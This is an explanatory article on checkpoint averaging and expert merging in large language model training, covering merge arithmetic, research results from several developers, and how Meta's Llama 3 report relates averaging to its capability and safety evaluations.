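# Checkpoint averaging and expert merging in large language model training: what developers report and how they check the final model

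## What does it mean to average or merge trained models?

Model merging combines the weights of several trained neural networks into one network of the same size. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. A large language model has billions of them. Command A, from the AI company Cohere, has 111 billion. Merging is simple arithmetic on these numbers. It needs no training data and very little computation, and the merged model takes no more computation to run than any one of the original models. Some developers average successive versions from a single training run, while others train specialist versions separately and then combine them.

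At each training step, the software runs the model on a batch of examples, computes a loss (a number that measures how wrong the outputs were) and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets how far the weights move. A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights saved at one point in training.

Language models go through the stages of training in roughly the same order. The longest stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text by training on trillions of words. Near the end of pretraining, the developer lowers the learning rate almost to zero, a phase called annealing, decay or cooldown. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) reports that the model's learning rate fell from 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 1 × 10⁻⁶ over 50,000 steps. Pretraining produces the base model, which continues text but has had no dedicated training in following instructions. All later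 training is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example prompts and answers. Next comes preference training on pairs of answers, one marked as better, and often reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Developers can merge models at any of these points, and more than once. Cohere merged specialist models after SFT, merged again after a later round of specialist training, and then trained the result further.

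### The linear merge

The simplest recipe is a weighted average. For K models with weights θ₁ to θ_K, Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, write it as

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \alpha_i\,\theta_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{K} \alpha_i = 1.$$

Each α is a merge coefficient, the share given to one input model. Each of the merged model's billions of weights is the average of the weights at the same position in the input models, using these coefficients. The inputs therefore need the same architecture, layer for layer.

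Because the shares sum to 1, the same merge has a second form. Subtract some reference weights θ₀ from every model, average the differences, and add θ₀ back:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{K} \alpha_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_0).$$

The equation holds for any θ₀, but it is informative when θ₀ is the model that all the inputs started from. Each difference is then the change from one course of training, and the merge applies a fraction of each change.

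The second form shows that an equal merge can contain unequal shares of its models' training. KBTG Labs' *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026) describes an equal merge of three 8-billion-parameter models: Qwen3-8B, which follows instructions; ThaiLLM-8B, which has extra pretraining on Thai text; and a finance model. The first two started from the same base model, but the finance model started from Qwen3-8B and so already contained all of Qwen3-8B's instruction training. Measured from the base, the merged model therefore has two thirds of the instruction training, one third of the Thai training and one third of the finance training.

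Shares that sum to 1 also mean that raising one expert's share lowers another's. However, a linear merge of linear merges is itself a single linear merge, as long as no training happens between them. Cohere considers this an advantage because it keeps a complicated pipeline readable.

Some merging methods are more elaborate than plain averaging. SLERP, or spherical linear interpolation, moves between two models along an arc instead of a straight line, which keeps the overall magnitude of the weights from shrinking. A task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of its starting model. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) scales this vector and adds it to a model's weights. TIES-Merging handles cases where models changed the same weight in opposite directions. Cohere tried SLERP and task vectors and found no significant improvement over plain averaging.

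### Averaging weights is not averaging answers

An ensemble, an older way to combine models, runs all of them on the same input and averages their outputs. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) compares this with averaging the weights. For k models, the ensemble computes (1/k) Σ f(x, θᵢ), while the averaged model computes f(x, (1/k) Σ θᵢ). The ensemble takes k times as much computation to run. The two can produce different outputs because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights, since each layer's weights multiply the results of the layer before.

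Two weights are enough to see the difference. Take the network

$$f(x) = w_2 \cdot \max(0,\; w_1 x).$$

A model with weights (w₁, w₂) = (2, 1) multiplies a positive x by 2 and then by 1, and a model with weights (1, 2) multiplies it by 1 and then by 2. Both models return 2x for positive x and 0 otherwise, so an ensemble of them does too. Averaging the weights gives (1.5, 1.5), and 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so the merged model returns 2.25x for positive x, which is 12.5% more than either original model returns.

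Averaging can fail much worse than this in bigger networks. Suppose a network computes the absolute value of x with two hidden units, as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Swapping the units doesn't change the function. But if we average the network with its swapped copy, each unit's incoming weight becomes the mean of 1 and −1, which is 0, so the merged model returns 0 for every input.

According to Crisostomi's *Model Merging* (2026), the units of a network with hidden layers of widths d₁ to d_L can be ordered in d₁! × … × d_L! ways without changing the function the network computes. A single layer of ten units has 3,628,800 such orderings. Models trained from separate random starts generally settle on different orderings, so plain averaging destroys what they learned.

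### Why a shared starting point usually helps

Models fine-tuned from the same trained model mostly avoid this problem. Their hidden units already had roles in that starting model, and fine-tuning tends to adjust those roles without reshuffling them, so a unit in one model still corresponds to the unit at the same position in another.

The descendants also tend to lie close together, and the error from averaging shrinks quickly as models get closer. In the two-weight network, if the second model is (1.6, 1.25) instead of (1, 2), it still computes 2x but is closer to (2, 1). The average is then (1.8, 1.125), which computes 2.025x. Song and Zheng give a general bound, in which the loss of the averaged model can exceed the mean of the two models' losses by at most (c/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the two models and c limits how sharply the slope of the loss can change.

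In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tested how much training two image classifiers must share before models on the straight line between their weights perform about as well as the classifiers themselves. They first trained pairs from identical random weights, giving each copy the data in a different order. For all but the smallest network, error along the line rose to the level of random guessing, so an identical random start was not enough. They then trained a single network part of the way before splitting it into two copies. The line between the finished copies showed almost no added error once the split came after 3% of training for a small network (ResNet-20), or 20% for a larger one (ResNet-50). For two of the networks, they also gave the copies a full-length run after the split and got the same result, so the shorter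 separate training does not explain the low error.

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, found the same contrast between fine-tuning and training from scratch. Pairs fine-tuned from the same pretrained image model had no barrier of raised error between them, while pairs trained from random weights had clear ones. On a clip art dataset, the distance in weight space was 178 for the fine-tuned pair and 822 for the other pair. On chest X-rays the two distances were much more similar, at 200 and 255, which suggests that distance is only part of the explanation and that the matching of the networks' units also contributes.

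Those experiments used image models, but Wolfe reports in *Model Merging*, a plain-language overview of the research, that versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned from the same weights also tend to have low error along the line between them. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) argues that adding two sets of fine-tuning changes to one pretrained model produces internal features close to the sum of those in the two separately changed models. To the extent that this holds, merging the models' weights gives nearly the same result as combining what the models compute.

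Starting from the same pretrained model makes a usable average likely, but a developer still has to check the result. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that models fine-tuned from one pretrained model on language tasks can end up in a few separate basins, meaning regions of low loss with higher loss between them. Differences in the order of the units were probably not the cause, since a search for a better ordering found the units already aligned. The basins could also reflect differences in behaviour, since models in the same basin tended to generalise in the same way to unfamiliar data. Wortsman and colleagues also found higher loss between models, mainly after fine-tuning at high learning rates.

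### What developers merge for

Cohere lists four purposes for merging models, including expert merging, checkpoint averaging and seed merging. Expert merging combines models with different strengths, such as one trained for code and another for safety, into a single model that keeps as much of each strength as possible. Checkpoint averaging combines checkpoints from different points in one training run. The random choice of examples at each step adds noise to the weights, and averaging cancels some of it. In seed merging, the developer repeats the same training with different random seeds, which determine such things as the order of the data, and averages the final checkpoints so that the result depends less on the choice of seed.

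The remaining purpose is to repair damage to one ability caused by training on another. At Cohere, this damage usually affected the handling of long documents, because the experts started from a model that could handle them and then trained on short texts. Averaging an expert with the model it started from recovered a significant proportion of the lost ability while keeping the new one. Crisostomi mentions the same repair for language models that had lost some of their ability to follow instructions after fine-tuning on animal sounds or robotics.

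What developers can expect of the merged model differs between these uses. Checkpoints from one run, or from repeats of it, are all trained toward the same behaviour, so their average should resemble each of them. Experts are meant to differ, so a code expert and a safety expert may answer the same request in different ways, and a developer can't predict from either answer what the merged model will do.

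### From Polyak averaging to model soups

Averaging weights from a single run is the oldest of these ideas. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, trace it to Ruppert in 1988 and to Polyak and Juditsky in 1992, who averaged the successive points of an optimisation run on convex problems, where any local minimum is also a global minimum. The technique is now usually named after Polyak. According to Wolfe, researchers in the mid-1990s proposed averaging the parameters of simple neural networks as a less compute-intensive alternative to an ensemble.

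Izmailov and colleagues adapted the idea to deep networks as stochastic weight averaging. They kept the learning rate high, or raised and lowered it in cycles, so that the weights kept moving around the edge of a region of good solutions. They then averaged the weights from different points in training to get closer to the middle of that region. With ten passes over ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the method improved the accuracy of a ResNet-50 by 0.8 percentage points.

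Model soups extended averaging from a single training run to many in 2022. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a pretrained image-and-text model, 72 times on ImageNet with different training settings. The best single model classified 80.38% of test images correctly, and the average of all 72 scored 79.97%. The researchers also made a "greedy soup" by adding models in order of accuracy on a held-out set and keeping each one only if it did not make the average less accurate. The resulting soup contained five models and scored 81.03%. An ensemble of the models scored 81.19%. In a separate comparison of 20 models that differed only in random seed, the ensemble improved calibration (how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right), but the soup did not. Gains on four text classification tasks were smaller than on images, and in some cases zero.

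The greedy recipe has to test every candidate average because averaging, unlike a training step, changes weights without using any examples. No training step produced the merged model, and training would not necessarily have stopped at its weights. Izmailov and colleagues found that the averaged weights often had a slightly higher training loss than the ordinary run, even though they did better on new images. Scores and safety results for the input models are therefore only indirect evidence about the merged one. Testing the two small networks above, for example, would have shown that each computes 2x, but not that their average computes 2.25x.

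## How is checkpoint averaging used in pretraining?

Developers average checkpoints partway through pretraining to estimate quickly how good the model would be if they lowered the learning rate and ended the run at that point. They also average checkpoints at the end of pretraining, and the result can become the base model. Both uses rely on averaging to cancel noise in the weights, and this noise is greatest while the learning rate is high.

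### Why averaging removes noise

Close to a minimum θ*, the loss is shaped roughly like a bowl. At ByteDance, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, describe it with the usual quadratic approximation,

$$L(\theta) \approx L(\theta^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta^*)^{T} H (\theta-\theta^*),$$

in which the matrix H records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The last term is the excess loss, the part that comes from missing the minimum. With a single weight and a curvature of 1, it is half the squared distance from the minimum. Two checkpoints at +3 and −1 then have excess losses of 4.5 and 0.5. Their average sits at +1 and has an excess loss of 0.5. That is far better than the mean of the two losses, 2.5, but no better than the better checkpoint.

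If n checkpoints scatter independently around the minimum, with errors of the same typical size, averaging them cuts the expected excess loss to 1/n. Checkpoints from a single run are not independent, though, because each one grew out of the one before. Squaring the average error gives n² products, each divided by n². Of these, n multiply a checkpoint's error by itself, and the other n(n − 1) multiply the errors of two different checkpoints. If the errors of any two checkpoints have correlation r, those mixed products are on average r times as large, and the fraction of the excess loss that remains is

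$$\frac{n + n(n-1)\,r}{n^2} = r + \frac{1-r}{n}.$$

If six checkpoints have a pairwise correlation of r = 0.5, the variance of their average is 0.58 times that of a single checkpoint, compared with 0.17 times if they were independent. Averaging more checkpoints with the same correlation would not bring this ratio below 0.5. Wider spacing should lower the correlation, but it also brings in older and worse checkpoints.

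Li and colleagues suggest that averaging works when checkpoints err in complementary directions, but if the loss is a convex quadratic, the averaged model's loss is never higher than the checkpoints' mean loss, whatever those directions are. The reduction from that mean is exactly half the variance of the checkpoints around their average, with each direction weighted by its curvature, so it depends on how spread out the checkpoints are. A high learning rate keeps them far apart. Once the rate is very low, they are close together and averaging reduces the loss very little.

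Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Extra-Merge*, looked for this scatter in real training runs. For a 124-million-parameter language model, they computed the loss along the straight line between neighbouring checkpoints, saved 500 steps apart. The loss was lower in the middle than at either end, which suggests that the run was bouncing between the walls of a valley. When they did the same between neighbouring averages of eight checkpoints, the loss fell steadily from the older average to the newer one, as it would along the valley floor.

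They also found that, in models of up to 2 billion parameters, five consecutive averages lay almost on a straight line, with more than 94% of their variance in one direction. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because neighbouring averages share seven of their eight checkpoints. A random walk in many dimensions, averaged in the same way, would give about 96%.

### How an average imitates a falling learning rate

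Lowering the learning rate reduces the same noise by making the steps smaller. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, a study from the Chinese company Ant Group, worked out how closely the two are related. Take checkpoints θ₀ to θₖ, and write uᵢ for the change in the weights between θᵢ₋₁ and θᵢ. Every checkpoint is θ₀ plus all the changes up to that point, so a merge with coefficients c₀ to cₖ equals

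$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,u_i, \qquad w_i = c_i + c_{i+1} + \dots + c_k.$$

Averaging keeps almost all of an early change, because nearly all the checkpoints contain it, but little of a late change, which only a few contain. With four checkpoints and equal coefficients, the merged model is θ₀ + ¾u₁ + ½u₂ + ¼u₃, where θ₀ is the first checkpoint and each u is the change from one checkpoint to the next. The fractions fall linearly, as step sizes do under linear learning rate decay.

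A developer can also work in reverse, choosing a decay curve and computing the coefficients that imitate it. Each coefficient is the drop in the curve from one change to the next: cᵢ = wᵢ − wᵢ₊₁, with cₖ = wₖ and c₀ = 1 − w₁. One popular curve is 1 − √s, where s runs from 0 to 1 over the decay. It falls steeply at first and then levels off. For four checkpoints, it gives the three changes strengths of 0.50, 0.29 and 0.13. The coefficients are then 0.50, 0.21, 0.16 and 0.13, and the oldest checkpoint gets the largest.

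Merging checkpoints only approximates a learning rate decay, because the run took all its steps at full size. With smaller steps, it would have reached different weights and computed different updates from them. Wang, Kong and colleagues (2026) proved in *QAM* that the saved checkpoints can't fully determine where a decay would have ended, because two loss functions can produce identical checkpoints but different endpoints under a decay. They also derived coefficients that give the right endpoint whenever the loss is exactly quadratic and the training is plain gradient descent. For three checkpoints and a linear decay, the coefficients are 2/9, 5/9 and 2/9, compared with 1/3 each in an equal merge.

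### ByteDance's experiments

Li and colleagues note that the reports on Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 mention averaging in pretraining without giving the details. To provide some, they trained models from scratch and averaged their checkpoints, a method they call Pre-trained Model Averaging (PMA). Their ordinary models had between 411 million and 70 billion parameters. They also trained mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word). The largest of these had 200 billion parameters and used 20 billion per token. In all the runs, they held the learning rate constant for most of training and then lowered it.

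Averaged checkpoints from the constant phase scored clearly higher than single checkpoints. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, averaging raised a 13-billion-parameter model from 31.1 to 36.6 and a 100-billion-parameter model from 54.3 to 61.6. The larger models gained less on some other benchmarks, perhaps because their scores were already close to the maximum.

The best spacing between checkpoints grew with model size, from about 4 billion tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model to 8 billion for a 13-billion-parameter model and 80 billion for a 100-billion-parameter model. At the end of training, averaging 15 checkpoints beat averaging 3 by almost a point across the benchmarks. The researchers chose 10 to balance the score against the resources needed.

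Early in training, averaging over longer spans lowered scores. After 204 billion tokens, averages of checkpoints 16 or 32 billion tokens apart scored below the unmerged model, probably because they included weights from the unstable start of the run. The noise argument depends on all the checkpoints scattering around the same minimum, and the older ones were still far from it. Giving recent checkpoints larger coefficients helped at this point. Later in training, the coefficients made little difference, and the researchers mostly used equal ones.

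They tested whether an average of checkpoints could predict the result of annealing by splitting a run of the 13-billion-parameter model after 1.4 trillion tokens. Each copy trained for another 250 billion tokens, one at a constant learning rate and the other at a decaying one. At first, averages of checkpoints from the constant-rate copy scored well above both copies. Later they were about level with the annealed copy. A developer could therefore estimate the finished model's scores without running a trial decay, although this direct comparison covers only one model size.

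Averaging can also rescue a failing run. The researchers trained a smaller model at a learning rate they had deliberately set too high, until its loss jumped and didn't recover. They then averaged three checkpoints from before the jump and restarted from the average, and training continued past the point where it had failed.

### Merging in place of the decay

Tian and colleagues left out learning-rate decay altogether. Their method, Warmup-Stable and Merge (WSM), raises the learning rate at the start, then holds it constant, and averages the latest checkpoints whenever the developer wants a finished model. The developer doesn't have to decide in advance when training will end.

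Researchers tested checkpoint averaging on a mixture-of-experts model with 16.3 billion parameters, already trained on 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. They trained one copy on another 400 billion tokens of higher-quality data with a normal learning-rate decay. They trained a second copy on the same data without decay and averaged checkpoints saved every 25 billion tokens. The best average scored 63.95 across the benchmarks, and the best checkpoint from the decay run scored 62.67. The researchers tried averaging different numbers of checkpoints and reported the best result, so selection may explain a little of the 1.3-point gap. The decayed model did slightly better on language-modelling loss, with 0.675 against 0.697 for the average.

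The amount of training an average covered mattered more than the number of checkpoints it included. Within a fixed window of 80 billion tokens, averaging two checkpoints instead of using one raised the score from 60.3 to 62.8, while going from four to sixteen added only 0.3. Correlated checkpoints should show these diminishing gains, since each extra one from the same window adds less new information.

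Tian and colleagues found that combining checkpoint averaging with learning rate decay added little, as we would expect if the two have the same effect. Averaging checkpoints from within a decay brought no improvement, and a decay that started from an averaged model had an advantage only at the beginning.

NVIDIA saw the same pattern in a much larger run. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 120 billion parameters, pretrained on 25 trillion tokens with a falling learning rate over the last 5 trillion. The developers saved a checkpoint about every 25 billion tokens and averaged checkpoints over windows of 125, 250 and 500 billion tokens (roughly 5, 10 and 20 checkpoints). At each point they kept the average that scored best on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, maths, code and reading. While the learning rate was constant, this average beat the current checkpoint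 by 2 to 4 points.

Picking the best of three windows slightly inflates the measured gain. If the windows were equally good and their scores varied independently by half a point, the best score would be about 0.4 points too high on average, which is a small part of a gain of 2 to 4 points. The inflation grows with the number of candidates, and the developers of one German-English model tested 22.

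The gap between NVIDIA's averages and its ordinary checkpoints narrowed once the learning rate began to fall, and by the end of training their scores were almost the same. In experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, averages that imitated a decay of about 500 billion tokens did better than a real decay, but those that imitated decays of 1 trillion or 1.5 trillion tokens did not. NVIDIA concludes that averaging works best as a substitute for short decays. Its main benefit may be in the middle of a run. NVIDIA estimates that, for a schedule like this one, averages could replace trial decays that use about 4 trillion tokens, or 16% of the pretraining compute.

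NVIDIA still chose a 500-billion-token merge as the base model for post-training. The scores of merged and ordinary checkpoints had nearly converged by then, so the merge probably scored about the same as the last ordinary checkpoint.

The base model's published scores probably describe the merged model after some further training. Pretraining ended with a 51-billion-token phase that taught the model to handle long documents. The 500-billion-token merge window can't fit inside that phase, so the phase very likely came after the merge. The scores include tests on inputs of up to a million tokens, which suggests they were measured after this phase. The other tests cover knowledge, maths, code, common sense, reading and several languages, and all the tests measure capability.

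### Averaging several runs

The Allen Institute for AI has used averaging differently in its open OLMo models, merging several midtraining runs that saw the data in different orders (seed merging). Midtraining is a shorter stage late in pretraining that uses higher-quality data and a falling learning rate.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that an average of three such runs matched or beat the best single run on all six data mixes tested. The best run is a harder standard than the mean or the latest checkpoint. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the developers averaged three runs of 50 billion tokens each. For the 13- and 32-billion-parameter models, they averaged three runs of 100 billion tokens each and one of 300 billion, which worked better than averaging only the three shorter runs.

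For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the institute merged two midtraining runs. The merged model scored 2.9 points above one run and 1.6 above the other on a group of maths tests. It gained almost a point on science-related multiple-choice questions and 0.4 points on tests that require a written answer. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) follows the same recipe, merging two runs trained on separate samples of 100 billion tokens. After merging, Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid both trained on another 100 billion tokens of long documents, so Olmo 3's gains were measured on the midtrained model, not the finished base model.

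These runs had already been through a decay, and averaging still helped. That seems to conflict with the findings of Ant Group and NVIDIA, but they averaged checkpoints from one run, and the Allen Institute averaged separate runs. Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Soup*, also from Ant Group, explain the difference by splitting the noise in two. Some of it changes from checkpoint to checkpoint within a run. The rest stays with a run from start to finish, for instance because of the order in which it saw the data. If N runs contribute K checkpoints each, the expected excess loss is

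$$B + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{N\,K_{\text{eff}}} + \frac{V_{\text{between}}}{N}.$$

B is the error that remains however many runs the developer averages, and K_eff is the number of independent checkpoints equivalent to the K correlated ones. For example, six checkpoints with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones. Adding more checkpoints from a single run shrinks only the middle term. If B is 1, V_within is 4 and V_between is 2, the error from a single run can't fall below 3, however many of its checkpoints are averaged. Averaging three runs with ten effective checkpoints each would reduce the error to 1.8.

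Huang and colleagues divided a fixed budget of midtraining tokens among several runs from one starting model, varying settings such as the data order, learning rate or optimiser. The average across these runs did better on benchmarks than the best average from a single longer run, and it kept its lead after both models went through the same post-training.

The Korean company SK Telecom averaged checkpoints from a single run. Its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 688-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model whose base model is the average of the last six pretraining checkpoints. These were about 1.6 billion tokens apart, so the average covered roughly 8 billion tokens, compared with NVIDIA's 500 billion. The learning rate had also fallen to about a tenth of its peak. Checkpoints this close together are probably strongly correlated, so the noise argument predicts a small gain.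 SK Telecom states that the merge was consistently stronger than any of the six checkpoints, but gives no scores with that statement. In the report's main results, the benchmark comparisons with other companies' models use the post-trained model.

SK Telecom calls its weighting 1 − √ and says that recent checkpoints get larger shares. But a decay curve of that name gives larger shares to older checkpoints under Tian and colleagues' formula, so the exact coefficients SK Telecom used are unclear.

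### What tests of a base model can show

None of these developers reports refusal or safety scores alongside the benchmark results when describing merging. They may still have run such tests, though many of these tests would have little meaning for a base model.

Capability is the easiest thing to check, but the result can depend on the kind of test. Wang and colleagues averaged public checkpoints of a 9-billion-parameter European model, spanning 1.56 trillion tokens of training, using either WSM's coefficients or their own. The WSM averages failed to write and end their answers normally. On maths problems, which require a written solution, they scored 33 to 36 points below the averages with the new coefficients. On tests of knowledge, reading and word meaning, the two kinds of average scored close together, with WSM's sometimes slightly ahead. A developer who used only those tests could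 have missed the problem. The window was unusually long, and Wang and colleagues warn against assuming that other WSM merges fail in this way. Still, the result is a good reason to test whether a merged base model can write full answers before training it further.

A developer can also check what a base model has learned, including dangerous knowledge that later training may teach it to withhold, and whether it repeats personal data from its training text or continues certain prompts with abuse. These checks make sense before the model has learned to act as an assistant because they concern the text it produces. They matter in their own right when a developer releases the base model, as NVIDIA and the Allen Institute do.

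Developers mostly have to wait until after post-training to test how an assistant treats its users, including whether it refuses harmful requests, whether it also refuses harmless ones, and whether it follows a developer's instructions. SK Telecom trained A.X K2 for this behavior after the merge. Its fine-tuning data included about 83,000 safety examples out of 9 million, and later rounds of reinforcement learning rewarded safe answers to hostile prompts. A refusal rate for the merged base model would not reflect this training.

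The boundary is somewhat blurred because developers, including NVIDIA and SK Telecom, now put some instruction data into pretraining. Their base models may respond to requests in a recognisable way, so a developer could count refusals. The count would be valid for the base model but poor evidence about the assistant built from it.

Testing whether averaging a base model changes the later assistant requires giving a merged and an unmerged base model the same post-training and comparing the results. Tian and colleagues did this with supervised fine-tuning and compared the models on language, knowledge, maths, code, reasoning and agent tasks. The model that started from the average scored 64.1, against 62.9 for the other, although it was slightly worse at code. Li and colleagues found no consistent benefit and no harm after fine-tuning. The same design would work for safety if the developer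 gave both fine-tuned models the same harmful and harmless requests and compared how often each one refused.

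## What does the Llama 3 report say about averaging?

Meta averaged Llama 3's weights at the end of pretraining and again during post-training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama Team, describes each practice in a single sentence. It is an early public account of averaging in a very large language model. The paper covers models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, which Meta released in July 2024 as Llama 3.1. Most of the training details concern the largest model, which Meta pretrained on 15.6 trillion tokens.

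### The average at the end of pretraining

Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter model in a long main run, then on about 800 billion tokens of long sequences, and then in an annealing phase. During annealing, it lowered the learning rate linearly to zero and used more data from its best sources. It then averaged checkpoints from this phase "to produce the final pre-trained model". The downloadable base model is therefore an average, and the benchmark results for the base model were presumably measured on that average.

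Meta reports that the annealing phase lasted 40 million tokens, which seems too short for averaging checkpoints. The main run had reached 16 million tokens per training step, and at that size the phase would end after two or three steps. The figure may be a misprint for 40 billion, the length of the annealing runs Meta used to test new datasets on its 8-billion-parameter model.

In either case, the average probably changed the model very little. The main run's schedule ended at a hundredth of the peak learning rate, and Ant Group and NVIDIA both found that averaging adds little once the rate has fallen. Meta gives no scores for the model before averaging, so readers can't check this for Llama 3.

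### One sentence on post-training

In post-training, Meta averaged models from experiments with different data or hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) "at each RM, SFT, or DPO stage". RM stands for reward model, which Meta trained on human comparisons to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. DPO, or direct preference optimisation, is a form of preference training that makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely, without using a reward model.

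Meta went through these stages in six rounds. Each round had roughly the following steps:

1. People compared answers from two different models and marked which was better and by how much.
2. Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far.
3. A recent version of the assistant wrote several answers to each prompt, typically 10 to 30, and the reward model picked the best.
4. Meta fine-tuned the model on these answers, together with synthetic examples and a small amount of human-curated data.
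5. Meta applied DPO, mainly using the newest comparisons.

On the broadest reading of Meta's sentence, the team averaged models at all three stages in each of six rounds, which would give 18 averaging points. Meta gives no count, and the word "or" could also mean that the team averaged only at some stages or only in some rounds.

On the broadest reading, six of the 18 averages would be reward models, which help select the assistant's training examples but whose weights never become part of it. Some of the other 12 may not have entered the released weights either. Meta writes that it fine-tuned "pre-trained checkpoints", which suggests that each round started again from the base model. If so, the averages from the first five rounds affected the released assistant only through the data they helped produce. The assistant's weights would then come from at most three averages: one from pretraining,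 one from the last SFT stage and one from the last DPO stage.

If Meta averaged models after the last DPO stage and did no further training, the released assistant is itself an average of several models. Cohere, by contrast, trained Command A further after its last merge.

The averaging Meta describes is closest to the model soups of Wortsman and colleagues, whose work Meta cites. The models it averaged should therefore behave similarly, although differences in their training data could matter for safety. Meta trained models on many mixtures of safety and helpfulness examples to see how the mixture affected refusals, but it doesn't say whether it averaged any of those models.

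### Experts that supplied data

Meta also trained two experts for Llama 3. It made the code expert by branching off from the main pretraining run and continuing on a trillion tokens, more than 85% of them code. It then post-trained this branch separately. The multilingual expert came from a similar branch, whose data was 90% multilingual.

Both experts helped Meta collect training data. The code expert generated answers for human annotators to compare. It later generated candidate answers, and Meta used the reward model to select the best. The code expert and Llama 3 also generated more than 2.7 million synthetic coding examples that Meta used in SFT. The multilingual expert helped Meta collect better annotations in languages other than English until pretraining finished. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* does not report that Meta merged either expert's weights into the main model. Cohere did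 merge its experts' weights, so the two companies used their "expert" models differently.

Passing on a skill through training data lets a developer inspect what the main model will learn. For about a million of the coding dialogues, Meta ran the generated programs through syntax checks and unit tests and kept only the dialogues that passed. A developer who merges an expert's weights instead can't look through them and remove the mistakes.

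### Missing details

For the language models, Meta doesn't state how many models went into each average, what coefficients they had or how the team chose them, so someone with the same data and computers could not repeat the procedure. Meta also publishes no comparison between an averaged model and the models that went into it.

The report gives more detail on averaging for an experimental version of Llama 3 that could recognise images. Meta kept the language model's weights fixed and trained an image encoder and the layers connecting it to the language model. It trained many versions with different data samples and settings, ranked them by performance and averaged the top K. It tested averages with different values of K and kept the best one.

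Meta states that these averages consistently beat the best individual model, but gives no figures. The method may partly explain the result, because if K = 1 was among the options, the chosen average could not score below the best individual model on the test used for choosing. Meta had not released the image models when it published the report. The finding does not necessarily apply to the language models, whose averages combined different weights.

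Meta did carefully compare the 405-billion-parameter model before and after another change, which was storing many of its numbers in an 8-bit format to run it faster. An early version sometimes produced corrupted answers despite strong benchmark scores. So instead of relying on benchmarks, the team compared the reward model's scores for 100,000 answers produced in the two formats. The same check would work for an averaged model and the models it was made from, and might catch rare failures that benchmarks miss.

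### Which version did the safety tests cover?

Meta's main safety tests measured how often the model gives an answer that breaks Meta's safety policy (the violation rate) and how often it declines a harmless request (the false refusal rate). Meta wrote more than 4,000 prompts for each capability or language. Some were attempts to get harmful answers, and others were harmless requests that sound risky.

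Meta also tested for specific dangers, including help with cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. The table gives the main results and the most specific description of the tested version.

| Test | Main result | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating training text word for word | 405B: 1.13% for short English passages, 3.91% for long passages in all languages | Pretrained model |
| Harmful and borderline requests | 405B: fewer violations but more false refusals than a rival open model | "Final" rates |
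| Running malicious code | 405B complied with 10.4% of malicious prompts, 70B with 3.8% | Model size only |
| Prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text) | 21.7% of attacks on 405B succeeded | Model size only |
| Personalised phishing, with an AI judge | 70B succeeded in 24% of attempts, 405B in 14% | Model size only |
| Autonomous ransomware attack | No break-in during 20 runs with 70B and 23 with 405B | Model size only |
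| Cyberattack study with 62 volunteers | No significant benefit over internet access alone | Model size only |
| Planning chemical or biological attacks, in teams of two | No significant benefit over internet access alone | 70B and 405B |
| Red teaming (experts searching for failures) | Several attacks worked across checkpoints | Several, including early checkpoints |

The memorisation test is the easiest to match to a model. It very likely measured a merged model, because it concerns the pretrained model, which Meta defines as the average of the annealing checkpoints.

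The violation and false refusal rates that Meta reports for the assistant probably describe the finished 405-billion-parameter model, after any averaging. The best evidence is that Meta calls these rates "final". Its account of red teaming also mentions failures in "early checkpoints", so the team did distinguish between versions. But Meta doesn't say outright that the rates are for the finished model, and it names no checkpoint. It says only that all results are for Llama 3.1, which is a family of models rather than one exact set of weights.

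The report doesn't say whether the other tests of the assistant came before or after the last average. Red teaming took place throughout development, and Meta used the findings to improve its training data, so at least some of it came before the last round of training. The two studies with human participants probably took weeks to arrange and run, so they may have used a version from an earlier round.

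Meta also tested Llama 3 both alone and with Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens requests and answers. In English, screening both requests and answers cut violations by 86% but roughly doubled false refusals. Those figures describe the combined system, so they don't apply to the language model alone.

Outsiders can't repeat the main safety tests because the prompts are internal to Meta. They can run others on the downloaded weights, and those results will apply to the released model. But they can't tell how averaging changed its behaviour without the models that were averaged.

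### Averaging in Meta's later models

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), which announced the next generation of models, lists three stages of post-training: light supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and light DPO. It doesn't mention averaging or merging. An independent compilation of Meta's public material, *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), lists the same three stages. Meta may still have averaged weights within any of them.

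The announcement also cites a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots, for "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. That rating is weak evidence about the Maverick weights that people could download the same day, because they were a different version.

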